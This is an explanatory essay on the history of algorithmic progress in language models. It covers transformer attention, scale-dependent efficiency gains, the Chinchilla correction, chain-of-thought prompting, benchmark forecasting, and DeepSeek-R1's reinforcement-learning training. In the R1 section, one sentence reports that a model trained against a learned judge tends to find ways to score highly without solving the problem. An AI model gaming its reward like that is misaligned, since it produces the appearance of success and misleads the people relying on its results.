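The output for "barked" is the weighted sum of the values, 0.090 × (1, 1) + 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 10), or about (6.74, 2.54). About two thirds of the weight falls on "dog", so later layers can use the information about who barked. The formula contains no distance, so "dog" could be hundreds of tokens earlier and contribute just as much. Without the division by √d, long keys would give very large scores, softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token, and the network would learn very slowly.

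The 2017 design runs eight of these calculations in parallel in each layer, each with its own weights, so that one can track grammar and another what a pronoun refers to. A single calculation of the same total size scored 0.9 BLEU lower. After each attention layer, a small conventional network processes every token separately. Since attention ignores word order, the transformer adds a pattern of numbers to each token to mark its position.

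### Why training runs in parallel

A recurrent network can't process token 1,000 until it has the state after token 999, so a passage of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in sequence. Each step uses little of a graphics chip's capacity. In a transformer, the calculation for one token does not need another token's result from the same layer. During training the whole text is available, so the network can process every position and make all 1,000 predictions in one pass. A mask sets the attention scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them zero weight and prevents the model from copying the token it is supposed to predict. A trained model still writes one token at a time, because it needs each token before it can predict the next.

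Attention also shortens the path between distant words. In a recurrent network, information from 500 tokens back has passed through 500 updates, but attention retrieves it in one step. However, each token's query is compared with every key, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Vaswani and colleagues considered this tradeoff worthwhile for single sentences. By their formulas, with 50 tokens each represented by 512 numbers, an attention layer needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent one, though the comparison reverses for long enough texts.

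Parallel training saves time but not operations, so a compute-equivalent gain does not include it. It mattered because it made much larger training runs practical. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took roughly 10,000 times as many operations as training the larger of the two main transformers from 2017.

### What the first results showed

The 2017 experiments already contained a rough measurement of the gain. These are the results for English to German:

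| System | BLEU | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system with attention | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Best earlier single model | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base version | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, large version | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base transformer beat Google's recurrent system with a seventh of the compute, so the gain in compute efficiency on this task was at least sevenfold. On English to French, the base version scored lower than its main rivals but used far less compute. The large version beat every earlier single model, using about a fifth of the compute that the best of them used. The team estimated the operation counts from training times and chip speeds, so small differences between them mean little.

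A factor of five to seven was a strong result, but it did not suggest that the design would replace nearly everything else. The other models in the table also used attention or parallel convolutions, so it does not show how far ahead of a plain LSTM the transformer was.

### Rebuilding the gain by experiment

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured that difference directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team wanted to find the individual inventions behind that gain. The figures here come from the paper's latest revision, dated late 2026.

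They started with ablation, replacing one component with its older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. They tested a transformer with 3.6 million weights, almost 50,000 times smaller than GPT-3.

| Newer component | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a different function inside each unit | 1.17× |
| Rotary position codes | 1.44× |
| Normalising values before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
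| A simpler form of normalisation (RMSNorm) | 1.09× |
| AdamW, an optimisation procedure that adapts the step size for each weight | 1.67× |
| Different schedules for the step size | under 1.05× |

Most of these gains are small, and they do not multiply. The separate tests predicted a loss of 3.55× from reverting four components together, but the measured loss was only 1.33×. Over the whole path from an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than in a Model T because the other parts do not suit it. Swapping one part at a time therefore overstates the value of each part. The combined figures also depend on the method. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7× for the four components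 and 5.9× for the whole path.

The total for small models came to about 76×, even with generous allowances from other studies for better data, better tokenisation and mixture-of-experts designs. The 22,000× figure is almost 300 times larger.

The team then trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They subtracted 1.9 from every loss as the part that no model can remove. At a remaining loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, which is the measurement cited above. At a stricter 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's loss fell faster with compute, with an exponent of 0.093 against 0.067 for the LSTM. A transformer without its newer components had an exponent of 0.089, so later refinements barely changed the slope.

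### Why a steeper curve makes the gain grow

Suppose the old method's excess loss, the part above the irreducible minimum, is aC^(−α) at compute C, and the new method's is a′C^(−β). To find the gain, let C′ be the compute at which the new method matches the old one:

a′C′^(−β) = aC^(−α)

C′ = (a′/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

gain = C/C′ = (a/a′)^(1/β) × C^(1−α/β)

If α and β are equal, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain keeps rising with C, even without further algorithmic advances. For the LSTM and the transformer, the exponent is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9. Gundlach and colleagues plot their extrapolations against the transformer's compute, so their exponent is β/α − 1, or 0.39, and each tenfold increase multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

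The transformer was a single discovery, but it acts like an increase in the rate of progress for as long as compute keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over plain transformers stays at a factor of 2. The measured speed of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the reference point, and the same models can show rapid progress or none.

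### The Chinchilla correction

The other scale-dependent gain in this history came from correcting a mistake about how to divide a fixed compute budget between more weights and more tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) concluded that, for compute C, the best number of weights grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. The large models that followed were trained on very little data for their size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher at one to two tokens per weight.

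Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that weights and data should grow at the same rate, at about 20 tokens per weight. To test this, they trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights instead of 280 billion and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with about 300 billion tokens for Gopher, according to *EfficientLLM* (2025). Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

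The original error came from details that matter mainly in small models. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) first reproduced the older result without a correction for batch size, which gives an exponent of 0.88 for model size. Counting the operations in the network's last layer, which the 2020 study had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.70. The 2020 study had also started every run with a warm-up, during which the adjustments to the weights increase gradually, of about 1.6 billion tokens, far too long for a small model. Correcting this lowered the exponent to 0.60, most of the way to Hoffmann's 0.5. Other groups have since confirmed that weights and data should grow together, as Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) report in *Chinchilla Scaling*, though the best ratio between them depends on the quality of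 the data.

The wrong split wastes a larger share of compute as budgets grow, because the two recommendations move further apart. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from correcting the split, which gives a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 7 at 10²³. The calculation assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice until 2022, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

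### A total of 3,360×

Extending the fitted curves to larger budgets gives a gain from LSTM to transformer of about 77× at the compute levels of 2017. This is slightly more than the 60× that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had inferred statistically. For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues use a typical budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations:

| Source of the gain by 2023 | Factor | Share of the total in logarithms |
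|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 split of weights and data | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the factors multiply. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total. The gap to 22,000× is a factor of 6.5, which could come from better data, better tokenisation, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

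If this is right, much of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries was two old discoveries becoming more valuable as compute grew. Someone training small models would have seen much slower progress over the decade. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total algorithmic gain at 10¹⁶ operations was perhaps 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would have given in ten years.

### How well the result holds up

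The 3,360× figure is much less certain than its three significant figures suggest. Judging by the model sizes, the largest LSTM run took about 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Even the 29× figure probably involves some extrapolation, since on the fitted curve an LSTM needs about 10¹⁸ operations to reach that loss. Gundlach and colleagues still gave the total for the same period as 6,930×, about twice the current figure, in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

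Their sensitivity analysis shows that the total depends heavily on the difference between the two exponents. When they make that difference 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×. The share of the two scale-dependent changes varies less and remains a majority throughout. An earlier summary by MIT FutureTech, the team's laboratory, put that share at 91% for the compute levels of 2025. Epoch AI's essay, which discusses an earlier version, adds that scale-dependence might itself vary with scale, so a difference in slope between small models might not persist in large ones.

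Some evidence supports drawing conclusions from small models. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reproduced several central results on language-model scaling using transformers with only two layers and contexts of 100 tokens. In speech recognition, *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) independently found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, with exponents of 0.197 for transformers and 0.167 for LSTMs. Neither study shows that an LSTM's curve stays straight up to 10²² operations, but the difference in slope does not seem to be specific to one laboratory's set-up.

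The measured gap also depends on the choice of LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues used a single-layer network typical of good practice before 2017, and during training it learned from connections across at most 32 tokens at a time. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The experiment could also understate the gap, because all the texts were only 128 tokens long. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in 2020 that LSTMs match transformers on the early tokens of a 1,024-token text but fall behind on later ones.

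*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared 380 training runs of xLSTM, a modern recurrent descendant of the LSTM that can train in parallel, with 292 runs of a standard transformer. At every budget from about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² operations, xLSTM reached a lower loss. The team includes Hochreiter, the LSTM's co-inventor, and its tests used contexts of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention takes comparatively more compute. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the older LSTM's shallow curve was due entirely to its fixed-size state. The transformer was the first design to combine parallel training with good scaling, but apparently other designs can do so too.

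Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data or post-training. Their result is about pretraining efficiency up to 2023 and does not apply to reasoning models.

### Byrnes's reading

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, draws a stronger conclusion from the same experiments in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He argues that the core learning algorithm has had one major advance, the transformer, and one significant mistake, which Chinchilla corrected. He guesses that everything else since 2018 amounts to perhaps a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. He attributes a factor of 2 to 3 to mixture of experts, under 1.5 to the other components that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and another 2 to tricks they did not test.

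This could be consistent with much faster published rates. Suppose the transformer is *N* times better than an LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10*N* times better at the scale of 2025, and nobody changes the algorithm in between. A statistical study that assumes equal gains at every scale would still record a tenfold improvement over those seven years.

Byrnes accepts that models also improved in other ways, and puts techniques for long contexts, better data, more efficient use of chips and reinforcement learning in separate categories, several of them important and hard to measure. As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a recent small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing instead of about $43,000. The saving of roughly 600× could come from cheaper hardware (6×), better learning algorithms (5×), more efficient code (2.5×) and better data (8×).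 These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show only that Byrnes's account is possible.

A commenter objected that the field has produced more than 40 innovations and that Gundlach and colleagues tested only about six. One of the others, the Muon optimiser, may be worth a factor of 2. A member of the Gundlach team replied that many of the untested innovations came after 2023, outside the study period. Byrnes, who acknowledges having no experience training language models, raised the estimate for later progress from 3–5× to 10× after comments like this.

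Another revision might weaken the two-breakthrough story. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture of experts as a constant factor of 2, but Tillman (2026), in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, cites later studies in which the gain rises with compute. One estimates 7× at 10²² operations and another 20× at 10²⁰. These estimates differ widely, but if either is roughly right, the period had at least three important scale-dependent changes, and Byrnes's allowance for mixture of experts is too low.

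### What people could have known

Most of the transformer's parts were public before 2017. Attention dated from 2014. Memory networks used it in 2015 without processing the text word by word, and in 2016 a group including Jakob Uszkoreit used it with hardly any recurrence to compare pairs of sentences. At Google, Uszkoreit then proposed replacing recurrence with attention, which started the transformer project. Several other teams were meanwhile trying to avoid sequential processing by using convolutions. An informed observer in early 2017 could have predicted that some parallel design would soon overtake recurrent networks in translation.

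The size of the effect was much harder to anticipate. Vaswani and colleagues claimed faster training and record translation scores, and showed that the design could also analyse the grammar of sentences, beating all but one earlier system. They planned to try it on images, audio and video. They found that larger transformers did better, but their largest had 213 million weights, and they made no prediction about much larger ones. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017), a survey that may include later revisions, gives the transformer a subsection and presents faster, parallel training as its main advantage. By 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues were treating the transformer as the standard design and training LSTMs only for comparison.

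A scale-dependent gain is easy to miss because researchers first test ideas on small models, where it is smallest. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage was about 8× at the lowest compute budgets they compared, and tuning an older method well can hide part of such a difference. In Droppo and Elibol's speech experiments, the LSTM was better at small sizes, and they expected the transformer to win only if the trends continued to larger ones. A laboratory that tested both designs at one small size would have rejected the transformer. The Chinchilla correction was nearly invisible at 10²⁰ operations, and finding it took hundreds of training runs. Byrnes suggests that researchers found it fairly soon after it started to matter.

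Comparing exponents would have given an earlier warning. The final experiments by Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight V100 graphics chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Vaswani and colleagues trained their large transformer for three and a half days on eight chips of the previous generation. So someone could have measured the difference in exponents within months of the transformer's publication, with about as much hardware and time as the original result took. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 2025 team already knew how to tune transformers, how to allocate data and which question to ask. Even with the right exponents, a forecast for 2023 could easily have been wrong by a factor of ten, as the 25% sensitivity test shows.

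Growing compute also makes such an advantage harder to overlook. Tillman imagines that nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. At current scales, even a poor implementation might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, so anyone who tried it would notice. On this argument, rising compute budgets roughly limit how long a scale-dependent method can go undiscovered, provided someone tries it. They also make a late discovery more abrupt, because the method's gain is larger at larger scale and arrives all at once.

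## Few-shot prompting and chain-of-thought, 2020–2022

Between 2020 and 2022, developers could calculate in advance how the average error of language models would fall, but particular abilities appeared at model sizes nobody had predicted. Some of these abilities also depended on how users wrote the prompt. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before a new question, and chain-of-thought prompting adds the reasoning steps to those examples. Neither method changes a model's weights, so both improved existing models.

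### Forecasting the loss

A developer can use a scaling law to forecast the loss of a large training run from small ones. The developer trains several small models, plots their loss above the irreducible minimum against compute on logarithmic axes, and extends the straight line through the points. In an invented example, this loss is 1.00 at 10¹⁸ operations, 0.80 at 10¹⁹ and 0.64 at 10²⁰. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by a fifth, so the forecast for 10²² is 0.41. The three small runs together use about 1% as much compute as the large one.

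Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, report that real measurements show only tiny deviations from such lines over several orders of magnitude, as long as model size, data and training length grow together. They argue that this made large models a safer investment, because a developer could work out beforehand what reaching a given loss would cost.

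OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion weights, over ten times as many as any earlier network. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern recalls that many people expected diminishing returns at this size, and that most observers, Gwern included, were surprised when these did not appear. The improvement was predictable from the scaling trend, but the people it surprised had not trusted the trend to continue.

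### Learning a task from the prompt

A few-shot prompt might contain three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word. The most probable continuation is the French translation of the fourth word, so a good predictor of text will produce it. Attention makes the examples in the context window available for every new token, but the model doesn't retain the task once they are removed.

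OpenAI's researchers expected larger models to be better at learning tasks from a prompt. GPT-2 had shown early signs of this ability, and they built GPT-3 to test whether it would improve with size, as the loss did. It improved, but they had no forecast for individual tasks comparable to the one for loss.

Ganguli and colleagues collect three cases in which a single ability improved abruptly as models grew. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the full model got 80%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, DeepMind's Gopher models with up to 6 billion weights scored below 30%, barely better than guessing, but the 280-billion version scored 60%. A series of Google models wrote correct programs 6% of the time at 68 billion weights and 13% at 138 billion, after improving very little over the previous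 hundredfold increase in size.

The loss can fall smoothly despite these jumps because it is an average over an enormous variety of text. Additions make up a tiny part of that text, so a large change in how well the model predicts them hardly moves the average. A developer in 2020 could therefore have forecast GPT-3's loss well without knowing whether it would be able to add.

### Writing out the steps

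GPT-3 was much worse at problems that take several steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presented a remedy that requires no training. In one example, the model was asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt also included a similar problem about tennis balls, already solved. When that solution gave only the answer, the model answered 27. After the solution was expanded to work through the arithmetic first, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

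The written steps help partly because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. PaLM, the largest model in the study, has 118. Each layer takes the output of the one below as its input, so without written steps the model has to reach its answer within 118 layers, however hard the problem is. When it writes "3", that token carries a result of all 118 layers back to the first layer, where the computation of the next token can use it. Ten written tokens allow up to 1,180 layers in sequence. The model also uses more computation on longer problems, because it writes more steps for them.

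Wei and colleagues tested other explanations using LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. LaMDA solved 6.5% of the problems with ordinary few-shot prompting and 14.3% when the examples in the prompt included written reasoning steps.

| What the model writes | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 6.5% |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4% |
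| An equation, then the answer | 5.4% |
| The answer, then the reasoning | 6.1% |
| The reasoning, then the answer | 14.3% |

The dots gave the model additional tokens to compute with but did not help. Wei and colleagues conclude that extra computation alone does not explain the gain. This fits the account above, because a dot is the same whatever the model has worked out, so it carries no intermediate result back to the first layer. Putting the reasoning after the answer also did not help, which is evidence against the idea that the examples merely remind the model of relevant knowledge. Many of the problems are too complicated for the model to turn into an equation without first working out in words what is happening.

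### What the steps were worth

These are the main GSM8K results from 2022 for three families of models. Today's leading models solve nearly all of these problems.

| Model | Weights | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 family (text-davinci-002) | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
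| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

PaLM scored 56.9% with only eight examples in its prompt, beating the previous record of 55%. That record came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on such problems and paired with a second model to check its solutions.

The table also gives a rough compute-equivalent gain. The 62-billion-weight PaLM with written steps did much better than the 540-billion-weight one without them. Google trained both on about the same amount of text, so on this test written steps helped more than an eightfold increase in training compute, though they made outputs longer. At 8 billion weights, they made results worse. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, so a lab that tried the idea only on them would have dropped it.

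The benefit was also uneven across tasks. On one-step arithmetic problems, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without chain-of-thought prompting. On a test of common sense, it gained less than two points. But on joining the last letters of two names, which is trivial for people, its score rose from 7.6% to almost 100%.

Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples were not necessary. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then asked for the final answer. With text-davinci-002, a later member of the GPT-3 family, this raised the score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, and on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step arithmetic problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. PaLM gained about as much on both.

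Accuracy depended heavily on the wording. On MultiArith, "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%. Examples with written steps gave 93.0%, still higher than any of the sentences.

### Are the jumps real?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They conclude that researchers cannot predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Chain-of-thought reasoning seemed to be an example, since it helped only very large models.

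In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that these jumps are a "mirage" created by how researchers score the models. If a model gets each digit of an *n*-digit answer right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*ⁿ. With five digits, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the score from 3% to 17% to 59%. Accuracy per digit grows steadily, but a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers makes the improvement look sudden.

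GPT-3's addition scores can be converted in the same way. The models with 6, 13 and 175 billion weights scored 1%, 8% and 80%. If the answers had three digits and the errors were independent, those models would have gotten about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. That rise is fairly even across the three sizes, and someone measuring individual digits could have predicted it. The calculation is only illustrative, because GPT-3 does not process numbers digit by digit and its errors are unlikely to be independent.

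Later work supports a mixed answer. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, which rises with the task's difficulty. No choice of metric makes the ability appear in a shallower network, so real thresholds exist, but this does not establish that any of the famous jumps came from one. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. In some cases, training runs differ only in their random starting point, yet some acquire an ability and others don't. The average over many runs then changes gradually, but the outcome of any one run is hard to predict.

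A smoother metric helps forecasters only if someone thinks to measure the right thing beforehand, and it doesn't account for the effect of prompts. With ordinary few-shot prompting, PaLM's scores on GSM8K rose slowly from 4.9% to 17.9% as the model grew, and extending that curve would have predicted modest progress. With written reasoning steps, the same models' scores rose from 4.1% to 56.9%. The more lasting lesson of the two papers seems to be Wei, Wang and colleagues' point that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

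### How long the method lay unused

In 2017, three years before GPT-3, Wang Ling and colleagues trained a network to solve maths problems through steps in ordinary language. In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues had language models write intermediate results on a "scratchpad", mainly to predict the output of computer programs. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) explains that Nye's team used both additional training and few-shot prompts. Prompting alone did worse than training in their experiments, which may be why it attracted less attention.

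Hobbyists had found the prompting method earlier still. According to Gwern, early users of GPT-3 and of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on it, noticed in July 2020 that the model failed at most multiplications but could often solve them when a fictional character worked through the steps in dialogue. GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed this widely, but the technique wasn't yet dependable. One commenter on *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a post about early prompting experiments of this kind, describes almost giving up several times before finding prompts that worked. In 2021, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell published a sentence very similar to Kojima's, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", but did not measure its effect across tasks. Kojima and colleagues later tested their sentence, which scored 72.2% on MultiArith.

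The basic idea therefore went unnoticed for about two months after GPT-3's announcement, and without a systematic test for more than a year and a half. The cost of that delay depends on how much the 2020 model could have done with it. Kojima and colleagues ran the original GPT-3 alongside its successor on MultiArith:

| Prompt | Original GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.3% | 17.7% |
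| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 19.0% | 78.7% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 8.1% | 33.7% |
| Eight examples with written steps | 44.3% | 93.0% |

A model that seemed to solve 8% of these problems could in fact solve 44%. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, takes this as a warning that tests before a model's release may miss some of its abilities. But the original GPT-3 still failed more than half of a fairly easy set of problems, and much of the later improvement came from further training. Chain-of-thought prompting probably became popular in 2022 partly because models had become good enough to benefit from it. An earlier paper on the technique would have changed what people believed about GPT-3 more than what they could do with it.

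### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One of them, MATH, came from his own group. It consists of about 12,000 competition problems for school students, and the record was 6.9%. At least one person had told the group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Between 60 and 70 forecasters took part through the platform Hypermind, with prizes of $5,000 per benchmark. These were their central forecasts for the first year and the results:

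| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to mislead the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters had expected MATH to reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so progress was almost exactly three years ahead of their forecast. Steinhardt had thought even the progress they predicted was surprisingly fast.

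The miss may be partly due to small prizes and a forecasting tool that limited how wide some predictions could be, but these probably don't explain most of it. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026 without those limits. The score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

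The MMLU result came from Chinchilla, through a better division of compute between weights and data. The MATH result came from Minerva, which Google released the day the forecasts closed. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) took PaLM and trained it further on a collection of web pages and scientific papers with 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, keeping the formulas intact. They then gave it a prompt with four worked solutions, had it solve each problem many times, and took the most common answer. This works because wrong attempts usually scatter across many different answers, so the right answer can be the most common even if only a third of the attempts reach it.

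| Size | PaLM | With mathematical training | With majority vote as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the largest model, better data added about 25 points and voting another 17. Size alone did much less, and the smallest model with both improvements scored almost three times as high as the largest with neither. All these scores relied on written solutions, without which voting over many attempts makes little sense. Memorisation seems an unlikely explanation, since Lewkowycz and colleagues found no copies of the test problems they searched for in the mathematical web pages, and changing the wording or numbers in 20 problems made no clear difference. In a sample of correct answers from the middle-sized model, about 8% rested on faulty reasoning.

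Had Minerva been released one day later, the best published score that Lewkowycz and colleagues cite would still have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high. But when they tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest publicly available language model, it scored 19.1%. A model that beat the forecast was therefore available before Minerva, but nobody had published its score on the full test.

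Forecasts for the next year were better. Steinhardt registered his own in July 2022, when he already knew about Minerva's method. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his prediction, and that the MMLU result was at the 66th. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better, but Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU badly again. In a separate tournament in 2022, generalist forecasters with strong records at first put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, a level that models passed a year early. Steinhardt attributes the low forecast to their failure to anticipate Minerva.

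Two benchmarks are a small sample, but they suggest that forecasters were much better at predicting gains from a known method than at foreseeing the method itself. Steinhardt listed most of the sources of the 2023 improvement in advance, though he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. He expected better ways of prompting models to write out their steps, but OpenAI instead had GPT-4 write solutions, kept those with correct final answers and trained the model on them. He credits this training with about 8 points. Leading models now solve nearly all of MATH, and neither MATH nor MMLU can still distinguish the strongest models from one another.

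## Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, 2024–2026

Chain-of-thought prompting relied on what a model had learned about working through problems from ordinary text. Developers of reasoning models train that skill directly, by giving a model problems with checkable answers and using reinforcement learning to make successful lines of reasoning more likely. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, but published few details of its training. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek described at length how it trained its R1 model, so R1 is the better example of the method.

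### How the training works

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a pretrained model with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. They first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. Each training step covered 32 questions in maths, programming and logic:

1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, with the reasoning first and the answer after it.
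2. A program scored every attempt by fixed rules. It compared answers to maths problems with the known solutions and ran code against test cases. Attempts also earned a reward for marking where the reasoning began and ended.
3. The training procedure compared each score with the other scores for the same question.
4. It adjusted the weights to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average attempts less likely.

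The rules did not assess the reasoning itself. The team avoided using a second neural network as a judge because, over a long training run, a model tends to find ways to score highly without solving the problem. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, making about 5.3 million attempts at about 208,000 questions.

The comparison between attempts gives each one a number called its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

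Here rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same question. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Correct attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
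| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | no signal | no signal |

DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation compares a model's attempts at a question with one another, so a rare success on a hard question changes the weights much more than a routine success on an easy one. The comparison also removes the need for a second network of similar size, which the older standard method uses to predict how much reward an attempt will earn.

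Two further terms limit how much each update changes the model. The first multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the attempt's new probability to its old one. Once this ratio passes 1 + ε for a successful attempt, raising it further earns no extra credit. The team found that a low ε discarded much of the training signal, while a high ε could make training unstable. For R1 they set ε at 10, so a successful attempt could become 11 times as likely before the limit applied. The second term is a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which the team replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

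If all the attempts at a question fail, the model learns nothing from it. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 16 attempts about 85% of the time. With a 10% chance, that falls to 19%. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds occasionally, which helps explain why it had little success with much weaker models. DeepSeek's base model had an advantage because its training text contained a lot of maths and code. Some of the web pages in that text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not include them on purpose.

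### What DeepSeek's models learned

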